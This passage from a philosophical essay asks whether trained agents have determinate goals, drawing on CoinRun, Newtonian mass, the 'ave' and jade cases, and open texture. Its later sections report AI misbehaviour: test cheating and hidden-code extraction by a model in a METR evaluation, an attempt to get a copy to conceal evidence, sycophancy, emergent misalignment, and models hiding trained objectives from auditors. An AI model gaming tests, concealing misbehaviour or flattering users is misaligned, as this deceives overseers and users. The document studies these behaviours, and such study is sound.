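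It is even clearer that a training recipe's bias doesn't settle which goal a particular agent has. If 90 agents in 100 run right and the other ten go to the coin, the recipe has a strong bias towards running right, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ten coin-seekers have the right-hand end as their goal. The bias gives the odds for an agent we know nothing else about, and we can learn from the agent's weights that the forecast was wrong.

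A defender of the historical answer can reply that what some things are depends on their past as well as their present state. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because people use "genuine" to keep track of where a note came from. People sometimes talk about agents this way too, for example when they ask whether an agent is doing what its training shaped it to do or has developed a fault. But when they want to know what the agent will pursue in a level with the coin in the middle, its origin matters only as evidence about its weights.

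The forecasting view is better for that question. Its defenders can still accept that inductive bias undermines one argument for indeterminacy, that the trained agent cannot distinguish the coin from the end of the level because the training levels did not separate them. When the red-diamond agents moved on to the red cross, their rewards gave them no reason to favour red over the cross, but they still developed a preference for red.

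## The answer that there is no fact until the goals come apart

A word can have two possible meanings that nobody has reason to distinguish until a new case fits only one of them. Speakers then have to choose, and several philosophers have argued that nothing in the word's earlier use favoured the meaning they chose. If these philosophers are right, there might likewise be no fact about whether an agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level when it has only met the two together. These cases are closer to the agent's than Quine's example of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because no new case ever separates Quine's two meanings.

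### Newton's two masses

Physicists who followed Newton expected a body's mass to do two things. Multiplied by the body's velocity, it should give the momentum, and it should stay the same however fast the body moves. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both. Rest mass, m₀, stays the same at every speed. Relativistic mass, m, gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, but it grows with the speed v:

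m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60 percent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 percent greater than rest mass. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres a second, the difference is about five parts in a billion, far too small for Newton's contemporaries to notice.

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field discussed what the Newtonians had meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that the word did not determinately refer to either quantity and that we should see it as partially referring to both. Philosophers also call this partial denotation. A sentence containing such a word is true if it holds on both readings, false if it fails on both, and neither true nor false if it holds on only one.

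| Newtonian sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |

One could similarly describe the CoinRun agent as partially pursuing the coin and partially pursuing the right-hand end of the level. "The agent is heading for the place where the coin is" would then be true in every training level, because it is true on both readings. "The agent would turn back from the end of the level for a coin" would be neither true nor false.

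The comparison is imperfect. No single quantity satisfies everything the Newtonians believed about mass, so they were wrong about something on either reading. The agent's behaviour in training, by contrast, fits both goals completely. Field's case also leaves out what might have led a Newtonian to adopt one reading rather than the other.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson described a case that supplies this in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), and Henry Jackman later adapted it. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* retells Jackman's version. A people called the Druids live on an island with no outside contact. The only flying things they have seen are birds, which they call "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Among the things they have encountered, "ave" therefore applies to the same ones whether it means "bird" or "flying thing".

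In one version of the story, an aeroplane flies over the island and a Druid called Edwin calls it an ave. When it lands and he sees that it is not alive, he goes on calling it an ave and concludes that he was wrong to think all aves were living things. In the other version, Edwin first comes across the aeroplane after it has crashed. It neither flies nor looks alive, so he doesn't think to call it an ave. From a distance he takes it for a house, and when he finds that it isn't made of wood, he gives up his belief that all houses are wooden.

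According to Jackman, Edwin believes in both versions that he has always meant the same thing by "ave". In the first, he thinks he always meant flying things. In the second, he thinks he always meant birds and was wrong to believe that only aves could fly. In both versions he thinks he has corrected a false belief about aves, but which belief he corrected depends only on whether the aeroplane was in the air.

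Jackman's *Linguistic Practices and Future Behavior* (1999) adds a case from the history of zoology. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later they named a zebra of a different build, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbred near the Zambezi river, where one type gradually faded into the other, and that both were races of a single species. The case suggests that the first name's range is an accident of history, since naturalists who had moved gradually south from Kenya might have applied it to all of these zebras.

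### Jade

Philosophers often say that a word for a natural substance has a definite meaning that its users may not know. Hilary Putnam imagined a visitor to Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. On his view, the visitor should not call it water, because "water" has always referred to whatever has the composition of the liquid in our lakes and rivers.

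Chinese speakers faced a real case of this kind with their word for jade. They had applied it to the mineral nephrite before they encountered jadeite, which is similar but has a different microstructure. According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, they extended the word to jadeite after some debate, although Putnam would have had them refuse. The reviewer concludes that refusing would also have been permissible, and that either choice would have made the word more precise.

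The review takes the story from Joseph LaPorte's book, which contrasts it with the histories of "topaz" and "ruby". People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, but they now also use it for blue stones of the same mineral. They don't use "ruby" for blue stones of the mineral that rubies are made of, which they call sapphires. Sharing a microstructure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a name.

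In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte concludes from such histories that sentences like "Whales are mammals, not fish" were vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made them true by refining the words. People commonly say instead that scientists discovered that whales are mammals. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with LaPorte that experts simply decided that jade was two kinds of thing.

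*Do We Need Two Notions of Natural Kind to Account for the History of "Jade"?* (2018) argues that this account of jade does not resolve the puzzle and that we need to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones. This distinction could also count against the claim that earlier use was neutral. If "jade" always named a common kind, which people recognized by its look and feel, then jadeite was jade from the start and the long debate ended with the right answer.

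### Open texture

In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann said that most of our words for things we can observe have an "open texture", his general term for leaving such cases undecided. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

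Waismann's first example is a creature in the next room that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and nothing we have said about cats so far settles which. He says the same of a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation.

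Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people waver over actual colours, and they can remove the doubt by agreeing on a sharper boundary. "Gold" has open texture. People may use the word consistently, but we cannot close the gaps in its meaning in advance because we do not know where they are. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". The word caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medicine has since separated these roles, and he thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother.

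Shapiro and Roberts list several ways speakers can deal with a case like this. They can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, let its meaning vary with the context, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

Waismann's examples mix two questions. He asks whether anyone can be absolutely certain that the creature is a cat, which is a question about knowledge. He also suggests that nothing determines whether it is a cat, which is a question about meaning. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticizes him for not properly separating the two. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to put much weight on his language about verification, and consider the second question the important one. For agents, the first question concerns underdetermination and the second concerns indeterminacy.

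### The argument from the order of encounters

The islanders, the zebras and jade suggest a common argument:

1. All past use of the word fits both candidates for its meaning.
2. Which candidate speakers later settle on depends on accidents, such as how they first meet a case that separates them.
3. Neither choice would correct an earlier error about what the word meant, and neither would be an error itself.
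4. The earlier use therefore favoured neither candidate.

The first two steps are not enough without the third. Suppose someone who has never seen a moose meets one in thick fog and calls it a horse. On a clear day she would have said it was some other animal. Her verdict depends on the weather, but this does not show that her word "horse" had been neutral between horses and large animals in fog. She made a mistake and would take it back after a better look.

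The better look also provides a test for the third step. If a choice survives once speakers know everything relevant about the new case, it probably isn't based on a mistake. Speakers who know the composition of both minerals still call jadeite jade. Each Edwin could take the aeroplane apart and still keep his own use of "ave". The islanders illustrate the second step perfectly, but they are imaginary. Jade is a real case, but it supports the third step more than the second, because the Chinese reached their decision after a debate and it isn't clear how much accident affected it.

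Jackman himself draws a different conclusion from the example of the islanders. He defends temporal externalism, the view that later use helps to determine what a word meant earlier. In *Construction and Continuity* (2020), he explains that later use matters when past and current use leave the meaning open. On this view, Edwin is right to say that he always meant flying things, or always meant birds, but the arrival of the aeroplane helps to make it true. Jackman admits that many people will find this unintuitive.

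*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* rejects the view. Edwin thinks that his understanding of "ave" has stayed the same while his beliefs about aves have changed. The paper argues that this understanding must also be a belief, and that it would have to include future events. Applied to the coin agent, temporal externalism would imply that the first level to separate the goals helps settle what the agent was pursuing in all the earlier levels.

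### Why the argument fails for a frozen network

Edwin's first meeting with an aeroplane changes how he responds to the next one. After seeing one fly, he will call a crashed aeroplane an ave too. A frozen network cannot change in this way, so the order of the separating levels does not affect it. The exception is a network with memory, which could carry something over from one level to the next until the program clears that memory.

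The order of the tests can still mislead the experimenter, as with the maze agents that seemed to seek yellow in one test and lines in another. But the order affects only which result the experimenter records first, since the agent would have made the same choices either way.

A defender of the argument could reply that the phrase "pursues the coin" has open texture even if the network's responses are definite. Suppose a frozen agent goes to the coin in some separating levels and to the wall in others, depending on small details of the picture. We might know all of its responses and still not know whether to say it pursues the coin, because the phrase was developed for people and animals, whose behaviour is seldom divided in this way.

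That reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting, because the conclusion is then about which words to use for an agent whose behaviour is already settled. We can make that choice as speakers did with "mother", for example by saying that the agent goes to nearby coins and otherwise to the wall. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that a word can be clear enough without settling every conceivable case, provided that it is clear in the situations where people use it. "Pursues the coin" is clear in the case of an agent that nearly always runs past coins in plain view, because it plainly does not describe that agent.

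### An agent that keeps learning

The argument is stronger for an agent whose weights are still changing, because the first level that separates the goals can affect how the agent responds to later ones. In Brown and Young's experiments, earlier training changed what agents learned from a second stage in which two features coincided. The question here is whether an accident in the first separating level could have a similar effect.

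A simple model from probability theory shows how this might happen. An urn starts with two balls, one marked "coin" and one marked "end". In each level that separates the coin from the end, the agent draws a ball at random and goes where it indicates. It then returns the ball with another of the same kind, as if succeeding at something made the agent more likely to do it again. Over many levels, the proportion of coin balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Three in four agents whose first draw is "coin" end up going to the coin in most levels, compared with one in four of those whose first draw is "end".

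Now suppose the urn starts with 5 coin balls and 95 end balls. The eventual proportion of coin balls averages 5.9 percent if the first draw is "coin" and 5.0 percent if it is "end". The first encounter hardly matters, because the agent already had a strong tendency to go to the end.

Real learning differs from collecting balls, and it might correct an early accident or exaggerate it. But the ball model distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse. An agent whose later goal depends heavily on the first level that separates the goals may have had no preference before then, while an agent whose later goal depends only slightly on that level may already have had a strong one.

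### The ACE agent

Armstrong and colleagues give the name ACE, after their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, to the agent that they let go on learning without reward. After the usual CoinRun training, it continued as follows:

1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.
2. The algorithm compared these images with situations from the original training that had or had not brought a reward. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
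3. A person looked at a picture that scored highly under each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps, with the chosen function taking the place of a reward.

They also made a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

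| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which moves right at random | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The reported behaviour fits these scores. In the level where the standard agent got stuck at the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent stayed stuck on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin beside the monsters and ended the level before they came near.

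All of these results come from the developers of a proprietary method, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm produces its two candidates. The best score depended on a person saying which candidate was correct, so the abstract's claim that the agent uses no new reward information in the new levels is true only of information from the game. The prudent version did not need this input and still beat the standard agent, though by less.

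Between the second and third steps, the system contained two candidate goals, and neither had been selected. If the person had picked the other picture, the same procedure would presumably have trained the agent to run right. In this case, a late event determined what the agent would pursue.

This result is weaker evidence about the network that had played the original levels. ACE has an explicit place for a reward function, and a human chose which one to use, but the network's own policy may already have favored one goal. The standard agent had learned from the same kind of levels and ran right. ACE's network may have done so too before its extra training, in which case that training replaced an existing goal rather than giving the agent its first. Armstrong and colleagues compare the finished agents and report no test of ACE's policy just before the extra training.

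### An experiment with copied networks

A trained network is a list of numbers, so an experimenter can copy it exactly and give each copy a different first encounter. This can't be done with people who have already seen their first aeroplane. The experiment could use small mazes with a coin and a marked exit.

During the original training, the coin always lies on the exit. The experimenter then saves the network and makes several hundred copies. One copy stays frozen and plays many mazes in which the coin and the exit are in different places, which shows what the network would have done before any new learning.

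The other copies are split into two groups and keep learning. In the first group's first separating maze, the coin is two steps from the start and the exit is far away, while in the second group's, the exit is close and the coin is far away. Every copy then practises in the same mazes in the same order, with the coin and the exit equally far from the start. The experimenter then freezes all the copies and tests them on the same mazes as the original.

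Reaching either object should earn the same reward and end the maze. If only the coin earned a reward, all the copies would learn to pursue it, and the experiment would show only that training works. With equal rewards, any preference would come from the copies' earlier training and from which object they happened to encounter first. In an actor-critic method, each reward has less effect as the critic learns to predict it, so the first few mazes might matter a lot.

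Copies within a group should differ only in the chance elements of their actions. If they end up as different from one another as the two groups are, then chance during learning is deciding their goals and the first maze is not. That would still support the view that the original training had not settled the matter, provided that the frozen copy had shown no preference. The possible results would bear on the question in different ways:

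| Frozen copy | Copies after further learning | Most natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always goes to the exit | All still go to the exit | The network already pursued the exit |
| Nearly always goes to the exit | The two groups differ lastingly | It pursued the exit, and some copies acquired a new goal |
| No overall preference | All come to prefer the same object | The policy was neutral, but the way it learns was not |
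| No overall preference | The two groups differ lastingly | The original training favoured neither goal |

Only the last result would closely match the case of the islanders, and only if the copies also stayed different through the long period of shared practice. If the groups became alike again, the first maze would have been like fog, which misleads someone for a while without changing what her words mean.

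The experiment would also create a difficulty for temporal externalism. Suppose some copies come to pursue the coin and others the exit. If later behaviour settles what an agent was pursuing earlier, the first group makes it true that the original network pursued the coin, and the second makes it true that it pursued the exit, even though all the copies share one past. A temporal externalist could say that the original network pursued both, or that it pursued each relative to a different future. It is simpler to say that it had not yet acquired either goal.

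### Is sensitivity to order already a disposition?

Someone who thinks that dispositions determine an agent's goal can reply that, when the original training ended, there was already a fact about what the network would become under each possible course of later events. Let w be the network's weights at that point, and let e be everything that happens to it afterwards, including the chance elements. The learning algorithm then determines the later weights, U(w, e), for every possible e. If the network would come to pursue the coin after one first encounter and the exit after another, it already had that disposition when the original training ended.

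This is true, but a disposition to acquire either of two goals is not the same as having one of them. A newborn would grow up speaking French in one family and Japanese in another. The child already has both dispositions but speaks neither language. Similarly, the function U can be definite without giving any reason to say that the original network pursued the coin rather than the exit.

Jussi Haukioja defends temporal externalism by appealing to a related disposition. He thinks the view is true of a speaker who would be disposed to re-evaluate her use of a word if she learned how her community will use it in future. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* objects that such a disposition must rest on a belief the speaker already has, which brings back the problem of beliefs about unknown events. The objection does not apply to networks, because a learning algorithm changes the weights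 by arithmetic and needs no belief about the future.

A speaker may sometimes lack even this sort of disposition. Jackman describes Derek Ball's account of claims about what might be the case. Suppose someone says the keys might be in the car, and a friend replies that they are on the table. The speaker can take the remark back or insist that it was right given what she knew. Ball thinks her response can help determine what she originally meant, even if she had no firm disposition to respond either way. A learning agent can be in a similar position if its future depends on chance, because its weights then fix only the probability that it will acquire each goal.

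A different version of the objection is harder to answer. Even an agent that keeps learning has a current policy, set by the weights it has when it enters the first level that separates the two goals. If those weights would take it past the coin in 97 levels out of 100, they bias it toward the end of the level before any new learning begins. Later experience might turn the agent into a coin-seeker, but people change their goals too, and we do not conclude that they had none before.

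The view that there is no fact therefore applies only to an agent whose current policy favours neither goal. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues do not seem to qualify, because they generally ignored the coin in the first levels they played that separated the goals. Some of the maze agents are better candidates, since they remained competent but had no preference between a line and a gem. For such an agent, the view that dispositions determine its goal leads to much the same answer, that it has neither goal more than the other. The two views still differ over the word "indeterminate", but not over the agent's weights, its choices or what it could learn to pursue.

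## Goals that coincide in the training of language models

A language model might learn to do what its users ask, or to give answers that a grader will approve of. The same answer usually serves both goals, so the question raised by the coin example, whether there is a fact about which goal a network has, also arises for systems trained on text and feedback.

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* notes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. One common stage uses a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and uses its predictions as the reward.

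Doing the task and obtaining approval coincide on all the prompts where the answers that do the task best also get the highest ratings. Unlike the reward in CoinRun, which followed the intended goal of getting the coin, a grader's reward follows the proxy, which here is approval. The reward favours neither goal if the grader never makes a mistake, but any mistakes create cases where the two goals differ and the reward favours approval. A model that learned from these cases to seek approval would have learned from a faulty reward, so this would not be goal misgeneralization.

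People can ask a language model, but not a game-playing agent, what it is trying to do. A language model also has concepts such as flattery, malice and the nineteenth century from pretraining, whereas a CoinRun network has to form its concepts while it learns to play. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) draws on an account in which later training selects a helpful and harmless persona from the many characters that a pretrained network can already imitate. Nobody can list all the goals that would fit this training. In CoinRun, people thought of the coin, the wall and the right-hand end as possible goals, but a set of example answers may fit any number of the concepts that a language model already has.

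### Several lessons in the same examples

Most of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to reproduce example answers and gets no reward. A lesson, as the term is used here, is a way of answering that fits the examples. Two lessons can coincide on the training prompts, just as two goals can coincide in training levels. The table gives one such pair for each of five experiments, though other lessons would also fit the examples.

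| Training examples | One lesson | A rival lesson | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums for which the user has proposed the right answer | Check the sum and say whether the user is right | Agree with the user | The user proposes a wrong answer |
| Restaurant reviews that get high scores whenever they mention ambiance | Score what the review says about the restaurant | Give high scores to reviews that mention ambiance | A bad review that mentions ambiance |
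| Answers in Spanish capitals, after an instruction to speak Spanish | Use capitals, and use Spanish if told to | Use Spanish and capitals | A prompt without the instruction |
| Computer code with security flaws | Write insecure code | Act as a malicious assistant | A question that has nothing to do with code |
| Outdated names of birds | Use old names for birds | Answer as if it were the nineteenth century | A question about what year it is |

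A lesson such as "use capitals" is hardly a goal, so these experiments are evidence about goals only if networks extend goals to new cases much as they extend lessons like this one.

The closest parallel to the coin is an arithmetic experiment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on prompts in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and asks whether it is correct. After training, they measured how often the model agreed with users who were wrong, and how often it found the right answer when the user proposed no answer. They averaged the results over at least five training runs.

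The model learned to agree with users who were wrong. The form of the examples may have contributed to this. Each example answer praised the user before working through the sum, so a model writing its answer from beginning to end would have to agree before it had written out any calculation. For comparison, the experimenters trained a model on examples in which some users were wrong and the answer corrected them. These examples separate the two lessons, as a randomly placed coin does in CoinRun.

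Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Training on the original pattern lowered the model's accuracy on the test.

### Changing the lesson by changing the instruction

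Wichers and colleagues then added to the training prompts an instruction that asked for the behaviour they did not want, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct". They left it out in the tests. The example answers stayed the same, but most instructions of this kind made the trained model less likely to agree with wrong users. In the review experiment, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading pattern. Instructions about a different feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

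Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea at about the same time, and the two groups agreed on one name for it. Tan's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

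One explanation is that the instruction leaves less for training to change. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the example answer a probability of p. One training step pushes it towards that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If an instruction raises p from 0.05 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.1, and the push shrinks in proportion. Tan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and a test by Wichers and colleagues supports it. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This pattern did not hold in a fifth case, where the untrained model did not follow the instructions.

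The instruction also changes which lessons fit the examples. Without it, an answer in Spanish is evidence that the model should use Spanish. When the prompt asks for Spanish, the answer fits equally well with following the prompt, which the model could already do. A level with the coin in the middle rules out the unwanted lesson, whereas the added instruction only adds an alternative that the network learns more easily.

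The method is sensitive to wording. "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well than the version with "Behave". The instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Models may still learn the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way could still show it under certain instructions, including some that did not appear in training and did not ask for the behaviour.

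This last result makes it harder to say which lesson a model has learned. The weights are fixed, but the model's behavior also depends on the text before the question, just as the behavior of a game-playing network with memory depends on earlier screens. Anyone who claims that a language model has a particular goal therefore has to say under which prompts the claim holds.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

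In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising result, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

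The educational examples are the more informative control. They also taught the models to write flawed code, so flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The insecure examples fit the lesson "act as a malicious assistant" and the educational ones do not, because a programmer who slips a security flaw into a customer's program is harming the customer, while a teacher who shows students such a flaw is not harming them. The secure code is a weaker control, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that it shares less than 5 percent of its prompts with the insecure set. That paper's own experiments mostly avoid this problem, since the harmful and harmless versions answer the same prompts in 12 of the 13 datasets it used.

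But models may become misaligned even without malice in the examples. Tan and colleagues trained models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, gives rates of misaligned answers after training on harmless preferences. The experimenters collected 150 answers to each of eight questions and had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

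| Training examples | Misaligned answers among the coherent ones |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 54 of 918 (5.88%) |
| Scatological preferences | 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) |
| Misaligned code, in an earlier study | 4.01% |

*Position* concludes that a harmless change in the training data can be enough to produce the effect. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that unpopular tastes lead the network away from its usual helpful persona, much as malicious code does. They found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts reduced the effect for unpopular tastes as well as for insecure code. It would be hard to explain why mentioning malice helps if the effect came only from unfamiliar data. Their case would be stronger if they had also tried an irrelevant instruction with the tastes, as they did with the insecure code, where it made no difference.

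The rates bear on which lesson a model learned. A model that had learned only to write insecure code should almost never give misaligned answers to general questions, and a thoroughly malicious one should give them very often. A model that gives them about 4 percent of the time fits neither description well. There is still a definite fact about how it responds, as there was about the mice that reached the cheese in only some positions.

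Other work suggests caution in interpreting the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, as earlier studies had, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to undo it almost at once. This apparent reversal depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the experimenters removed these differences, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned.

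### How narrow and broad lessons grow together

It may be hard to stop training at a point where a model has learned the narrow lesson but not the broad one. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait in the training domain with how often they showed it elsewhere. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved both frequencies together, along a curve that was much the same across model families and sizes.

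If x is the rate in the training domain and y the rate elsewhere, the relationship is approximately

Φ⁻¹(y) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(x),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and a rate of 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a is −1.5 and b is 1. A model that shows the trait in 84 percent of cases in the training domain then shows it in about 31 percent elsewhere. Training for less time would lower the second rate mainly by lowering the first.

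The slope b can change, however. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers of the network, models still learned unsafe behaviour in the training domain but showed less of it elsewhere. In the invented example, halving b would reduce the rate elsewhere from 31 to 16 percent. How broadly a model generalizes from the same examples can therefore depend on which weights training can adjust, which is a form of inductive bias.

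The way the examples are presented also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful advice into the prompt without training the model. When eight pieces of harmful financial advice appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4 percent of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as documents, 0.7 percent were. The results for sports advice were almost the same. Because there was no training, the experiment shows only how a model uses its context. But it fits the results with instructions, since in both cases the effect of the same harmful content depended on what it seemed to be an example of.

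### Old bird names and thousands of other surprises

Betley and colleagues later studied what they call weird generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known case, in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. The training examples were equally consistent with learning to use old bird names and learning to answer as if in the nineteenth century. Someone who saw only the model's answers about birds would have no reason to expect a strange answer about the year.

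In hindsight, it is easy to see that pretraining made the second lesson available as a rival to the first, and that fine-tuning only had to select it. Old bird names in the pretraining text would have come mostly from old books, along with much else from their time. A network that started from random weights and was trained only on bird names could not have learned to answer as a Victorian.

Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training examples but lead a model to show one of eight unrelated behaviours. Researchers had previously found a few dozen such cases by hand or by accident. The team also asked machine learning researchers to predict these side effects from 64 of the datasets. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 percent.

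These figures do not measure how often ordinary training has surprising effects, because the search selected for surprising datasets. Ye and colleagues do cite one case from practice, a report by Anthropic that a dataset about business skills had made one of its released models, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. The language model's forecasts were also successful, and if it could usually tell from the examples which unexpected lesson a network would learn, the choice among the rival lessons was not arbitrary, even though most people could not foresee it.

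### When the task and the score come apart

In a coding test, solving the task and getting a good score are goals that usually coincide. They diverge when the test has a bug or when a forbidden shortcut leads to the answer. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found many such cases when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same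 setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

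METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from what counts as success. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets scores, while counting it as failure measures how well the model does tasks by permitted means. The second method may understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve honestly the tasks it cheated on.

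The cheating does not establish that the model's goal is the score. The model did not cheat on every task, and METR says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In some attempts, the model may have misunderstood what the task allows. That explanation fits less well with other incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

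The results also don't show how the model came to behave like this, because METR's evaluation measured the finished model. If training rewarded solutions that passed faulty tests, the reward favoured cheating and the model learned to cheat. If doing the task and scoring well always coincided in training, the case is closer to the coin example.

METR thinks that such open misbehaviour is in one way reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The goals "behave well" and "misbehave only when nobody will notice" coincide in every situation that developers monitor, so developers cannot select for one over the other by training against the misbehaviour they detect, however much they train.

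### Searching for a goal that researchers put there

In the cases so far, nobody knew beforehand which lesson a model would learn, but an audit can start from a model whose goal its trainers know. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model whose objective, which it concealed, was to exploit systematic errors in reward models. They asked four teams to investigate it. The experiment therefore concerned two competing goals, doing the task and obtaining approval. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes it as a blind auditing game used to analyse eight techniques for finding such an objective.

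Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later made a public version with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. To show that it had acquired the objective, they tested it in situations unlike its training, and it still favoured what reward models would reward. However, it hid the objective from an automated system that tried to expose it.

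In audits of this kind, investigators can look for a goal without being told what it is, and their answers can be checked. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one automated investigator uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models.

A larger set of tests had more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and did best, at 58.0 percent, with a tool that used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining a network's internals helped with some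 models but were less successful overall.

The investigator's success depended heavily on which behaviour it was looking for. It easily discovered flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers. Other behaviours appear only in special circumstances, which the investigator first had to produce. This may be why the varied prompts helped, since more kinds of prompt give more chances of finding a separating case.

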